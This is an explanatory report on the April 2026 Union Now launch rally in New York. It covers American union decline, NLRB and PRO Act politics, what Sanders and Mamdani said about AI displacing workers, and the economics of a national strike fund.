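# The Union Now launch rally of April 2026 and American workers' fear of AI

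## Unions in the United States in 2026

Union Now is an American nonprofit that raises money for workers who are unionizing or on strike. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, launched it on 12 April 2026 at a rally in New York with Senator Bernie Sanders and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Speakers called AI and robots a threat to jobs, and *Rolling Stone* asked whether the working class can organize before AI crushes it.

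In 2025, 10.0 percent of American wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Union Members* (2026). This share, called union density, was above 30 percent in the 1950s. Membership peaked later, at about 21 million in 1979, because the workforce kept growing while density fell. The Bureau's comparable series starts only in 1983, when density was 20.1 percent and membership was 17.7 million, so the figures for earlier decades are rougher.

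The union membership rate is 32.9 percent in government and 5.9 percent in private companies. Each sector has a little over 7 million union members, although the private sector employs far more people. Among workers aged 16 to 24, the rate is 4.7 percent.

Analysts disagree about whether 2025 marked a turn for unions. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Union membership rose in 2025*, reported that unions represented 16.5 million workers, 463,000 more than a year earlier and the most in 16 years. That total includes people who work under a union contract without joining. The Capital Research Center, a critic of organized labor, told readers not to expect a resurgence in *Great union inflection point or dead cat bounce?* (2026). The critic has the better case on density, the share of workers in unions. The private-sector rate did not change, and the survey has no October data because of the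 government shutdown, which makes a rise of a tenth of a percentage point hard to interpret.

### From authorization card to contract

Most private employers fall under the National Labor Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1935. The act created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). As Henderson (2026) explains in *What Is the National Labor Relations Board?*, the board protects the right to form unions and investigates unfair labor practices, meaning conduct by an employer or a union that labor law forbids. The act does not cover farm workers, domestic workers, supervisors or independent contractors, including many gig drivers.

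An organizing drive begins with employees talking to one another and signing authorization cards saying they want the union to represent them. Once 30 percent of the workers in a proposed unit have signed, the union can petition the NLRB for an election. Organizers usually wait until they have well over half, because support tends to shrink once management starts campaigning. An employer can also recognize the union based on the cards, without an election, but few do.

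The NLRB's regional office decides who may vote and sets a date. In the weeks before the vote, managers and hired consultants argue against the union. To win, the union needs a majority of those who vote, not of everyone eligible. The legal news service Law360 reported a new legal challenge to that rule in *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions*.

After a union wins an election, the NLRB certifies it, and the employer must recognize it and bargain in good faith, which requires meeting and making proposals but not reaching agreement. Pay and conditions mostly stay as they were until the two sides agree on a first contract and the members ratify it. If talks fail, workers can strike, but under a 1938 Supreme Court decision an employer may hire permanent replacements for those who strike over pay and conditions. Workers who strike over an unfair labor practice keep the right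 to their jobs. Established unions have strike funds that replace part of strikers' lost wages. New unions often have little money for this, which is one of the gaps Union Now hopes to fill.

Airlines and railways fall under the older Railway Labor Act, which differs at almost every step. A separate agency, the National Mediation Board, runs the elections. To get an election, a union needs cards from at least half the workers in an occupation across the entire company, so flight attendants at a national airline cannot organize one base at a time. Contracts have no expiry date. Workers may strike only after federal mediators declare an impasse and a 30-day cooling-off period has passed, and even then the president and Congress can delay or end the strike. An airline worker fired for organizing generally has to sue in federal court because the NLRB has no jurisdiction.

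### When an employer fires an organizer or stalls

Firing someone for organizing is illegal. The worker has six months to file a charge with the NLRB, whose regional staff investigate and either dismiss it or issue a complaint. A complaint goes to an administrative judge, then to the Board in Washington, and often to a federal appeals court, because the Board cannot enforce its own orders. A worker who wins gets the job back, plus lost pay minus whatever he or she earned elsewhere. The law provides for no fine. Someone who found another job quickly may collect almost nothing, years after the organizing drive collapsed. The NLRB's lawyers can ask a judge for an injunction to restore the job sooner, but in 2024 the Supreme Court made such orders harder to get, in a case that Starbucks brought.

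Wimbish, who covered the rally for *The American Prospect*, wrote that employers routinely break organizing campaigns by firing their leaders and face no serious penalty for it. *No Holds Barred* (2009), by Kate Bronfenbrenner of Cornell University, examined a sample of NLRB elections held between 1999 and 2003. Employers fired workers in 34 percent of the campaigns and threatened to close the workplace in 57 percent. Much of the evidence came from union organizers, who are not neutral, and it is two decades old.

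Stalling negotiations costs an employer even less than firing workers. If a company refuses to bargain, the NLRB can order it to do so, but the Supreme Court held in 1970 that the Board cannot impose any term of the contract. A company that disputes an election result can also refuse to bargain in order to get the dispute before a court. Delay helps management. A year after certification, workers who have seen no gains can petition to remove the union, and by then many of those who voted for it may have left.

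These incentives explain much of why first contracts take so long. Jody Calemine, legislative director of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, told a House hearing on 3 December 2026 that the average is 431 days, as Gruenberg (2026) reported in *AFL-CIO's Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*. Bloomberg Law put the average at 465 days in 2022. Some delay would occur even without these incentives, because the parties have no earlier contract to amend and must negotiate every clause. These averages leave out unions that never got a contract, so the typical wait for a newly organized group is probably longer than either figure.

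### Why membership fell

One account of the decline puts the economy first: imports and automation closed unionized factories, and new jobs appeared in industries where unions had never taken hold. The figures for 2025 fit. Density is 17.8 percent in utilities and 13.6 percent in transportation and warehousing, against 1.8 percent in restaurants and bars, 1.3 percent in professional and technical services and 0.8 percent in finance. (The last two are office industries, where AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist, tends to be high.)

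According to Bureau of Labor Statistics totals, the number of wage and salary workers grew from about 88 million to 147 million between 1983 and 2025, while unions lost 3 million members. If unions had lost no members, the share of workers in unions would still have dropped from 20.1 to about 12 percent. Four fifths of the fall therefore reflects unions' failure to gain members as the workforce grew. These are net figures, so membership gains in government jobs hide some of the losses in factories.

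That does not explain why unions did not expand into the industries where jobs were growing. Trade and industrial change also cannot fully explain the decline of unions, because the unionized share of manufacturing workers fell too, from about 28 percent in 1983 to about 8 percent in recent years. Canada also lost factories, yet roughly 15 percent of its private-sector workers belong to unions, more than twice the American rate.

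Unions and their allies answer that employers stopped them and the law let it happen. The firings and delays described above are the direct evidence. The higher unionization rate in government also suggests this, since public employers seldom campaign against unions as private ones do, although government jobs also face no foreign competition and cannot move abroad. In *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, published in In These Times, the labor organizers Rand Wilson and Peter Olney point to the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. It let states pass "right to work" laws, under which workers can decline to pay a union that bargains for them, and they argue that these laws crippled organizing, above all in the South. But union density stayed above 30 percent for years after 1947 and membership grew for three decades, so Taft-Hartley may have limited where unions could expand without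 starting the decline.

Surveys do not support workers' loss of interest as a general explanation for the decline of unions, though some workers did not want one and organizers do lose elections. The Economic Policy Institute's *Building Worker Power*, a joint project with the AFL-CIO, reports that 48 percent of nonunion workers said in 2017 that they would vote for a union, a share half again as large as in a similar survey in 1995. Union density fell over the same period. Workers risk nothing by telling a pollster they would vote yes, but they may lose their jobs for supporting a union at work, which is part of what the employer-resistance account predicts. The most plausible explanation is that industrial change moved the jobs, and that employers, with little to fear from the law, kept unions from reaching them.

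### Approving of unions, wanting one and having one

Nelson has said that 70 percent of workers "want a union". That resembles a Gallup (2026) figure for approval of unions. Gallup asked 1,200 adults in August whether they approve or disapprove of labor unions, and 71 percent approved. The sample included retirees, managers and people without jobs, and the poll did not ask whether they would join a union. Approval was last higher in 1959, and it had fallen to 48 percent in 2009. Fewer, 47 percent, wanted unions to have more influence, while 26 percent wanted them to have the same amount and 23 percent wanted them to have less. The 47 percent is a record, according to *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (Axios, 2026). Among Republicans, 52 percent approve of unions, but only 19 percent want them stronger.

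Another figure in circulation is that 60 million workers would join a union if they could. Wimbish credits it to the Economic Policy Institute. The 48 percent from 2017 gives almost the same number. About 130 million wage and salary workers had no union representation in 2025, and 48 percent of them is roughly 62 million. This is the best available estimate of demand, but it relies on an old survey and a hypothetical vote.

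It also allows a rough test of Nelson's claim that 70 percent of American workers want a union. Even if all 16.5 million workers whom unions already represent are glad of it, adding them to those 62 million gives 54 percent of the workforce. That would support a claim of about half, but not 70 percent.

Neither number by itself means more organizing. *Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, compares the Gallup result with the firm's own count of organizing filings, which were falling in 2026.

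### The labor board in late 2026

Workers who do try will find the NLRB in poor shape. President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member, in January 2025, which left the five-seat Board without the three members it needs to decide cases for much of that year. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026. In August, the Senate confirmed James Macy, a former management lawyer, by 51 votes to 47, according to Harrison's *Republicans install anti-worker majority on NLRB* (2026). Republicans now hold three seats and a Democrat holds one, with the fifth empty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended legal protection against removal for members of independent agencies, so a president can shut the Board down again by firing members, as Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) notes.

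By custom, the Board also needs three votes to overturn its own precedents. Harrison, of the openly pro-labor paper *People's World*, cites journalist Matt Bruenig's count of 28 rulings at risk. One is the 2023 *Cemex* decision, which lets the Board order a company to bargain if it refuses to recognize a union with majority support and then breaks the law. Another effectively banned captive-audience meetings, in which employers require workers to attend anti-union talks. In September, the new majority overturned its first precedent, on how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. In October, the Supreme Court declined to hear Cemex's appeal, as Law360 reported in *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*. The company must therefore bargain, but the Board can still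 drop the doctrine for other employers.

The NLRB has too few staff to handle charges. Boyle (2026), in *Trump's NLRB Doesn't Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, accused the agency's leaders of making complaints harder to file instead of asking for more employees, and in the autumn the agency closed its Memphis office to save money. On 30 October it announced favorable case-processing figures. Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026) found on the agency's dashboard that dismissals had risen 49 percent in a year. Because of this rise, a shrinking backlog is not evidence of better enforcement, though the rise does not prove that the agency is turning away good cases, since some of the charges may have deserved dismissal.

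### The PRO Act and its prospects

Labor's proposed remedy is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, which Democrats first introduced in 2019. It would address most of the weak points above. Employers who commit unfair labor practices would pay fines, and illegally fired workers would recover more than net back pay. Injunctions would be easier to get, and captive-audience meetings would be illegal. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract within a set time, an arbitrator would set the terms. The bill would also override right-to-work laws in 26 states and ban permanent replacement of strikers.

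Supporters of the PRO Act disagree about whether it includes card check, the rule that an employer must bargain with a union once a majority of workers have signed union cards. Gruenberg lists card check among the bill's provisions, while Wilson and Olney complain that it is missing. The version that the House passed in 2021 allows card check only where an employer's illegal conduct has tainted an election.

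Opponents object most to the strike provisions. Virginia Foxx, a Republican who used to chair the House labor committee, said at the December hearing that under the bill unions would win every strike. Calemine said at the same hearing that raising union density to 30 percent would bring the average worker $14,000 more a year. That exceeds the gap between median union and nonunion pay, which is $230 a week, or about $12,000 a year, before adjusting for occupation, age or region.

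The elections of 3 November 2026 revived the PRO Act. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and, by Scripps News' count in *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), at least 51 seats in the Senate. Gruenberg (2026) reported in *Labor rolls out agenda for the new Congress* that AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler made the bill the federation's top priority in a speech a week after the elections. In the same speech, she also called for human control over AI and no "robot bosses".

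The House looks likely to pass the bill, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Leaders of several Democratic caucuses, including the Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus, have called for abolishing that threshold, but only once their party governs. Trump could also veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. Law360's *Labor Eyes Progress As Dems Seize Control Of Congress* describes labor advocates as looking to enactment after Trump leaves office, which means 2029 at the earliest. Even then, Nelson's own profession would gain little, because the bill as Democrats have written it so far amends the National Labor Relations Act but not the Railway Labor Act.

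## The rally of 12 April 2026 and what was said there about AI

The rally took place seven months before those elections, on a Sunday afternoon at Terminal 5, a music venue on the West Side of Manhattan. Entry was free. Friends of Bernie Sanders, the senator's campaign organization, handled reservations, according to Hoodline's *Bernie And Mamdani Bring Union Heat To Midtown Labor Rally* (2026), an AI-assisted preview. But labor leaders led the event, according to *Sanders and Mamdani back launch of nonprofit to support union organizing* (Daly, 2026).

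People's World, in *Weingarten, AFA's Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit*, placed the crowd on a Hudson River pier, but Common Dreams (2026) and Hoodline both place the rally at Terminal 5, which is close to the river. Some of Mamdani's lines in People's World also differ from the transcript that the New York City Mayor's Office (2026) published as *Mayor Mamdani Delivers Remarks With Senator Bernie Sanders*. The transcript is the safer source for the mayor's words.

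The singer Josh Ritter opened with an acoustic set, and Nelson joined him for "This Land Is Your Land", Fuller reported in the *Rolling Stone* article *Can America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?* Nelson then hosted the program. Mamdani and Sanders spoke at either end, with union officers and workers in between, according to Brisack (2026) in *What Starbucks Taught Me About Union-Busting*. Brisack helped found the Starbucks baristas' union, and most of the others who wrote about the rally work for unions or left-leaning outlets. Their praise of the mood in the hall therefore warrants some skepticism, though their quotations largely agree.

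### Sara Nelson and the 2019 shutdown

Nelson has been a union member since 1996 and president of the Association of Flight Attendants since 2014, according to CUNY TV's *AFA-CWA Union Leader Sara Nelson on Labor Solidarity* (2025). The union represents about 55,000 flight attendants at 20 airlines. PBS credits Nelson with winning $54 billion in pandemic relief for the airline industry, although the airlines also lobbied for it.

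Most people outside the industry first heard of Nelson in January 2019, during a 35-day federal government shutdown. About 800,000 federal employees were locked out or working without pay. On 20 January, while accepting an award from the AFL-CIO, Nelson called for a general strike to support them (Common Dreams, 2019). On the last day of the shutdown, so many air traffic controllers stayed away from work that flights stopped at a major New York airport. President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon.

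It is hard to say how much of this was Nelson's doing. 48 Hills' *If you're done with poverty, build your union* describes Nelson as "widely credited" with spurring the end of the shutdown, and PBS goes further, attributing the grounding of air traffic to the strike threat. But the flight attendants never walked out. The absent workers were air traffic controllers, who belong to a different union and may not legally strike. Nelson's call added to the pressure on the White House, while the controllers' absences directly disrupted air traffic. The episode still helps explain Nelson's later emphasis on strikes, because a few hours of missing labor in the right place ended a shutdown that a month of negotiation in Washington had not.

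### What the speakers asked for

Nelson asked for money, saying that employers can "starve workers during a fight" and that Union Now would give workers the means to hold out. According to CWA, the flight attendants' parent union, Nelson also told the crowd that unions had been in decline ever since Ronald Reagan fired striking air traffic controllers in 1981. The decline began earlier, as union density and membership had both peaked before then. The firings did, however, show private employers that they could replace strikers and get away with it.

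Mamdani offered the city's support and called higher union density "the most effective tool" against income inequality. The mayor also pointed to having appointed Julie Su, who ran the federal labor department under President Biden, to the new post of deputy mayor for economic justice. A mayor has little formal power over organizing at private companies, which federal law governs. Much of the support Mamdani could point to consisted of public appearances, such as joining Sanders on picket lines with striking nurses and Starbucks workers.

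Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said the union had organized 283 new groups of workers since 2022 and that 76 of them still had no first contract. That is more than a quarter, even at a large, established union that can afford lawyers and negotiators.

The workers' stories were mostly about retaliation and delay. Steve Buckley works at the SoHo store of the outdoor-equipment retailer REI, where employees formed the company's first union in 2022. Ten more stores followed. Buckley described surveillance, targeted firings and mass layoffs, and said that four years later the SoHo store still had no first contract. According to People's World, Buckley tells people who suggest looking for work elsewhere that making the store "less shitty" through a union is a way of getting a better job.

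Jerome Sloss, a Teamster who delivers packages for Amazon, said that organizing co-workers is hard even before an employer retaliates, because "the cost of living and exhaustion drowns out my words", as Wimbish quoted the speech. Sloss ended by arguing that protest achieves nothing "unless we're willing to withhold our labor and shut the system down". Brittany Norris, a Delta flight attendant on the committee trying to unionize the airline, said that strikes and public actions cost money and that workers supply the time. A classroom aide talked about living in New York on $30,000 a year.

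Others came from Microsoft, New York University, Starbucks, Wells Fargo and Whole Foods. Connor Spence, the president of the Amazon Labor Union, also spoke, as did officers of the building-service workers' union and the Writers Guild of America East.

Sanders closed the rally and asked for more than the other speakers. He wanted a rebuilt union movement, an end to the influence of super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit), and a Democratic Party that belongs to the working class. Most of his speech was about wealth. He said that Elon Musk owns more than the bottom 53 percent of Americans and that 938 billionaires had gained $1.5 trillion in 2025, and he told Musk and his friends to "go to hell".

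### How much of the rally concerned AI

Speakers at the rally said little about AI, as far as the record shows. Mamdani's speech, about a thousand words long, has one sentence on it: "AI and robots are coming for human jobs." The next sentence is about the erosion of worker protections, and the one after that is about companies that exploit people. Mamdani did not say which jobs or how soon, and he proposed nothing aimed at AI in particular.

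No full transcript of Sanders's speech has turned up. The most detailed account, a news report republished by the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online, paraphrases his remarks on AI. Sanders warned that "the worst is yet to come" unless the economic and political system changed. He cited the push by Musk and other billionaires to invest in robotics and AI to replace workers, and Jeff Bezos's plan to raise $100 billion to buy manufacturing companies and automate them. In both examples, Sanders treated AI as something billionaires do to workers, so it was part of the speech's main subject.

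In the audience, Fuller heard a member of a local carpenters' union worry that AI would hit like a "freight train" in the coming years and that neither party had a pro-worker plan for it. About halfway through the rally, a man shouted "Fuck Sam Altman", referring to OpenAI's chief executive, and people applauded. These are only two people, but polling suggests that many voters share the carpenter's concern. In his Fox News op-ed *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which 79 percent of voters were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. In the same survey, 56 percent worried that they or someone in their family would lose a job within a year.

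Fuller may have been giving AI more weight than the program did when he told Sanders afterwards that there had been "a lot of talk" about it that day. Wimbish and Brisack were both in the hall, and neither mentions AI. CWA and People's World don't mention it either, and Common Dreams has only a phrase in its opening line and Mamdani's sentence. Reporters covering unions may well have left out some remarks on technology, so these accounts do not prove that nobody else raised it. Still, the program included a video game worker, a technology worker from *The New York Times* and a writers' union officer, all from fields where AI exposure is high, and nobody reported any of them mentioning it. The workers whom reporters did quote talked about managers, rent and lost years, and AI is probably not the most pressing threat to someone who has waited four years for a first contract.

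### Sanders's argument about who benefits

The fuller treatment of AI came after the rally, when Fuller interviewed Sanders. The senator's answers are short and move between topics, but they add up to an argument with four premises:

1. AI and robotics are bringing the most consequential industrial revolution in history.
2. The billionaires who own the technology want to use it to cut labor costs.
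3. The technology could instead raise everyone's standard of living, so what matters is who gets the benefit.
4. Unions are the strongest force for making the political system answer to working people.

The conclusion is that workers need stronger unions if they are to share in what AI produces.

The historical claim is mostly about speed. Sanders told Fuller that AI makes the shift from farming to industry look "very slow and tepid". In the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), Sanders's staff had written that the agricultural revolution took thousands of years and the industrial revolution more than a century, while "artificial labor" could reshape the economy in under a decade. The argument depends on AI putting many people out of work so quickly that they cannot easily retrain or wait it out, not on its being the largest revolution ever. At a rally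 in Maine, Sanders made a smaller claim, comparing AI only with the history of the United States, according to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders warns of 'the most transformative economic revolution'*.

Sanders said the investors' goal is "to throw workers out on the street and reduce labor costs". Bezos's $100 billion plan fits that description. But owners' motives matter less to whether jobs disappear than Sanders suggests. A company whose competitors automate will be under pressure to do the same, whatever its owners want. And an owner who wants only to save on wages may end up hiring if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

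Sanders's claim in the interview was about who benefits, and he did not oppose the machines themselves. He asked whether it would be a bad thing if robots could help and the work week fell from 40 hours to 20 "with no loss in pay".

In a hypothetical factory, two workers each earn $1,000 for a 40-hour week and each make 400 parts, so labor costs $2.50 a part. Then a robot doubles what a worker can make in an hour. The owner can keep the gain by laying off one worker and having the other make all 800 parts, which cuts the labor cost to $1.25 a part and saves $1,000 a week, less whatever the robot costs. Or both workers can stay and get the gain as free time, working 20 hours each for the same $1,000. The factory then still makes 800 parts a week, and labor still costs $2.50 a part.

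So Sanders is right that the technology does not settle the matter. But in the same example, an employer would not choose the 20-hour week unprompted, because it would save nothing on labor to pay for the robot. A company that agreed to it alone could also lose business to a rival that chose layoffs and cut its prices. Such a deal would therefore have to cover a whole industry, by contract or by law, and would probably have to split the gain between companies and workers. Sanders's own 2024 bill is more modest and would shorten the standard week to 32 hours without loss of pay. With the same robot, a 32-hour week would lower the labor cost to about $1.56 a part if the company could sell the extra output, leaving some of the gain for each side.

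The connection from there to unions is looser than it looks. Sanders called the trade union movement "the strongest force" in reply to a question from Fuller about democracy, not AI. Unions would have to act through politics, by organizing voters to elect a government that listens to workers and decides how to share the gains. They can also bargain over technology directly, but only where they exist. In finance and in professional services, where much of the work is the kind AI can do, about one worker in a hundred belongs to a union. Sanders seems aware of this gap, as the remedies his office put forward with the 2025 committee report include more than doubling union membership. Doubling it would mean about 29 million members, or 20 percent of today's workforce, which is roughly the share in unions in 1983.

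### What the interview leaves open

Fuller asked Sanders twice about job losses and did not get a direct answer either time. The first question was whether robots would take the manufacturing jobs that politicians of both parties hope to bring back. China already has "lights out" factories, so automated that nobody needs the lights on. Sanders described how much time he was spending on AI and mentioned an event with labor leaders in Washington that Thursday. The Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs* covered that event. Fuller then asked, "You don't see job losses as inevitable?" Sanders said the struggle was over who benefits, and moved on to the 20-hour week.

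That answer may mean no, since mass unemployment is avoidable if workers can win shorter hours instead of layoffs. Elsewhere Sanders has sounded much more certain of losses. In the Fox News op-ed, Sanders tells anyone in the workforce that "there's a good chance it will take your job", and Sanders's office said in October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. That would be about two thirds of the country's wage and salary jobs. Sanders probably means that these losses will happen if workers do nothing, which would make the warnings consistent with the interview. In an interview with Gizmodo, Sanders called it "doable" to use AI and robotics to end poverty, so long as ordinary people control the future. But Sanders does not say how likely each outcome is, which a worker deciding whether to retrain would want to know.

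The idea of a race comes from *Rolling Stone*'s headline, not from Sanders. He talked about speed but gave no date by which unions must have grown, and Fuller did not ask for one. Nobody at the rally discussed the evidence on whether AI is displacing workers faster than unions can organize them.

### The exchange on abundance

Near the end, Fuller raised a disagreement inside the Democratic Party. Some Democrats want to concentrate on supply, with fewer regulations, faster permits and cheaper building. This program is called "abundance", after a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Fuller said many of its supporters are skeptical of unions because they think unions raise prices.

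Sanders, who was mayor of Burlington, Vermont, for eight years, conceded that bureaucracy is real and slows things down, "often unnecessarily". But he called it "absurd" to think that just doing away with regulations would solve the crisis facing the working class. He argued that the country needs a union-led political movement that fights for health care for all, a living minimum wage and millions of affordable homes.

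This responds to the view that deregulation is enough, which few abundance Democrats hold. It doesn't address the point about prices, which deserves a reply. The strongest version of that point is that when a union wins higher pay or larger crews on a housing or subway project, other workers often cover the cost as tenants, passengers and taxpayers. About 94 percent of private-sector employees are not in a union, and many earn less than the union members whose wages they help pay. Higher costs also mean that a fixed budget builds less, so anything that adds to the price of each home works against Sanders's goal of millions of affordable homes.

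The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim better than a broad one. New York spends several times as much per mile of subway as Stockholm or Rome, partly because it puts more people on the same job. But Sweden and Italy are far more unionized than the United States, so the problem is particular staffing rules and how public agencies manage projects, not unions as such. Most American home building is nonunion, yet homes are still scarce and expensive.

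The objection is stronger against the 20-hour week. In the factory example, the two workers get 20 free hours each, but the people who buy the parts get nothing, because labor costs $2.50 a part both before and after the robot arrives. If the employer instead kept both workers on full time and cut the price, customers would share in the gain, and most of those customers are workers too. Sanders asked whether AI will benefit billionaires or working people, but working people who make a product and those who buy it can want different things from AI.

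## Union Now and the idea of a national strike fund

Union Now also began fundraising at the rally. Nelson wants a single national fund that, unlike individual unions' strike funds, works across unions and reaches people who do not have a union yet.

### Founders, legal form and money

Daly reported that Nelson described Union Now as a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities. Donors can deduct their gifts, so a $1,000 gift costs about $760 for someone who itemizes deductions and pays a 24 percent tax rate. Charitable status also makes it easier for foundations to give.

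Wimbish names seven people who helped found the group. Besides Nelson, they include Richard Bensinger, the AFL-CIO's former organizing director, who later advised the first Starbucks baristas to unionize, and Jon Hiatt, the AFL-CIO's former general counsel and chief of staff. Faye Guenther is president of UFCW Local 3000, a large local of mostly grocery workers in the Pacific Northwest. Courtney Laudick lobbies for National Nurses United, and Evan Sutton is a national organizer of the Tesla Takedown protests.

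The seventh is Hamilton Nolan, a labor journalist whose role is less clear. Nolan claims only to have been "helping informally", according to *Big Labor's New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026), an article by LRI Online, a consultancy that works for employers. The day before the rally, Nolan announced the launch in the newsletter *How Things Work* under the headline "How To Put Money Directly Into Union Power". Nolan's writing about the fund is therefore more promotion than outside reporting.

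The source of the start-up money is unknown. People's World found no funders listed on the group's website in April, and none of the speakers named any. A spokesman told Wimbish that several unions had expressed interest in contributing. Wimbish thought the fund probably needs money both from major unions and from thousands of the people who make small online donations to Sanders, Mamdani and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It was unclear whether those politicians would share their mailing lists.

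### Three uses for the money

Some of the money would go to workers who still have their jobs. Nelson told Wimbish that many people who want to organize a workplace also work a second job, and a grant would replace that income so they could spend those hours organizing. Someone who works 15 hours a week at a second job for $20 an hour would need $300 a week to replace that pay.

Another use is to support workers whose employers fire them illegally, while they contest the dismissal or look for a new job. Any back pay comes years later. Brisack describes how Starbucks organizers scrambled to set up GoFundMe pages whenever the company fired someone. Some did well, but others had too many people depending on them, including one for workers in Ithaca, New York, who lost their jobs when Starbucks closed every store in town after they had all unionized.

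The third use is strike pay, but accounts differ on which strikes would qualify. In April, Nelson told People's World that the fund would support strikes for recognition "and contract strikes too". By summer, Nelson (2026) described it more narrowly in *How to Win the Next 250 Years for the Working Class*, an article in *The Nation*, as supporting workers "organizing or striking for recognition and first contracts". Brisack had put it the same way in May. The difference matters a great deal for the budget, because established unions sometimes strike with tens of thousands of members when old contracts run out. Those unions have their own strike funds. New groups don't, since most unions collect no dues until there is a first contract.

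Union Now may also offer more than money. LRI Online describes a mission statement about unions sharing money and tactical support in campaigns against large employers, and Sanders told Wimbish that workers need help "both financially and legally". Nelson, however, said the aim was to keep the group "really simple" so that it adds to what other groups already do. These include the Emergency Workplace Organizing Committee (EWOC), a volunteer network that teaches workers how to start a union.

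The founders had not decided how to choose among applicants. They were considering a workers' council to approve grants and planned to open applications after the first fundraising. Nelson named Amazon, Delta and Starbucks as early targets, because big wins there would help every other campaign, but said no grant was final.

### What charity law and labor law allow

A charity must serve the public and may not exist mainly to benefit particular private people. Relieving poverty and distress counts as a public purpose, so a charity can safely give a hardship grant to a striker who cannot pay the rent. There is good precedent from the Hollywood strikes of 2023, when the Entertainment Community Fund and the SAG-AFTRA Foundation helped writers and actors who had no paychecks, and several film stars gave at least $1 million each, according to The Conversation (2023).

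Paying every striker the same weekly sum, regardless of savings or household income, is harder to defend as charity. Unions do not have this problem because they are tax-exempt as labor organizations, under a different section of the tax code. Union Now would probably have to assess each striker's need, which would require forms and records and delay payments.

Defending people's legal rights can count as charitable too. In 1979 a federal court accepted that argument from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, which pays for lawsuits against unions. Legal help for a worker fired for organizing should qualify for similar reasons. But a charity may not support candidates and may do only limited lobbying, so Union Now could not make passing the PRO Act its main work.

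The Coworker Solidarity Fund, which pays stipends to workers who organize, chose instead to be a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can do more political work. The fund's *Worker Funds* explains that its founders thought this was the best legal structure for mutual aid among workers without a union. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Recipients have to treat the stipend as taxable income, and in some states it may affect their unemployment benefits.

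Labor law permits most of what Union Now plans, with a few legal risks. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that workers whom a union pays to help organize are still employees with full legal protection, so workers should keep that protection if they take a grant in place of a second job. Grants made shortly before a union election are riskier. In 1973 the Court set aside a union's election win because the union had offered to waive fees for workers who signed up before the vote. An employer could similarly argue that a grant to people about to vote was meant to buy their support, especially as Nelson says Union Now will work directly with unions.

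A fired worker who wants full back pay must make a reasonable search for other work, so a grant that let someone stop looking could reduce what the employer eventually owes. A union that pickets for recognition generally has to petition for an election within 30 days, which puts a time limit of sorts on recognition strikes. Airline workers cannot hold such strikes, and under the Railway Labor Act strike pay would not help Delta's flight attendants until long after a union vote.

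### What has happened since April

Nelson told Wimbish in April that Union Now would see how much it had raised over the next four to six weeks and then send the money to workers. That period ended in May. No announcement of a total, a grant, staff or a board of directors has turned up. The latest information found is Nelson's article in *The Nation*, dated 30 June 2026, which restates the group's purpose but gives no figures. More than five months later, it is still unclear from outside whether any worker has received money.

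The editor of the blog Naked Capitalism raised early doubts about this when republishing the report on the rally by Wilkins (2026). The editor wrote that several news articles and the sponsors' websites gave no details of the group's plans, and wondered whether Sanders and Mamdani would use their fundraising lists to steer money to workers or whether the rally was "more of a one-off feel-good event".

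Two innocent explanations could account for some of the silence, but not for the lack of a total. A new charity needs time to get its tax status, and one that pays workers during an organizing drive has good reason not to name them. American charities have to file public annual returns showing their income, salaries and grants. If Union Now's financial year is the calendar year, its first return is due in May 2027, with a possible extension to November.

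### What $10 million would pay for

Suppose Union Now raised $10 million and paid each person $500 a week, the amount the United Auto Workers (UAW) promised its strikers in 2023.

| Who receives $500 a week | Cost per week | How long $10 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 strikers | $15 million | Under 5 days |
| 2,000 strikers | $1 million | 10 weeks |
| 400 fired workers | $200,000 | 50 weeks |
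| 200 organizers | $100,000 | 100 weeks |

In every row the money buys 20,000 weeks of support for one person. The rows differ in how many people must be supported at once for the money to achieve anything. A strike against a large company works only if thousands stop work together and can stay out, so a fund that runs out within a week will not put pressure on the company. An organizing drive starts with a handful of people at each site, so two hundred people with free evenings for nearly two years could start drives at a great many workplaces.

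A promise to support fired workers also helps more people than the fund has to pay. Suppose a committee of 20 people is deciding whether to go public, and the employer will fire one of them. Supporting that person for a year costs $26,000, but all 20 are afraid of being the one fired, so a guarantee made in advance gives all of them some reassurance. This works only if workers believe the money will be there, which is a reason to announce clear rules and hold a reserve. Union Now does not appear to have done either.

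A small fund could still pay for small strikes. At $500 a week per worker, a strike at a store with 25 workers costs $12,500 a week, so $1 million would cover ten such stores for eight weeks. A part-time barista who works 25 hours a week at $18 an hour would lose $450 a week, less than the strike pay. For the best-paid autoworkers in 2023, who earned up to $1,280 a week, $500 was about 39 percent of their pay.

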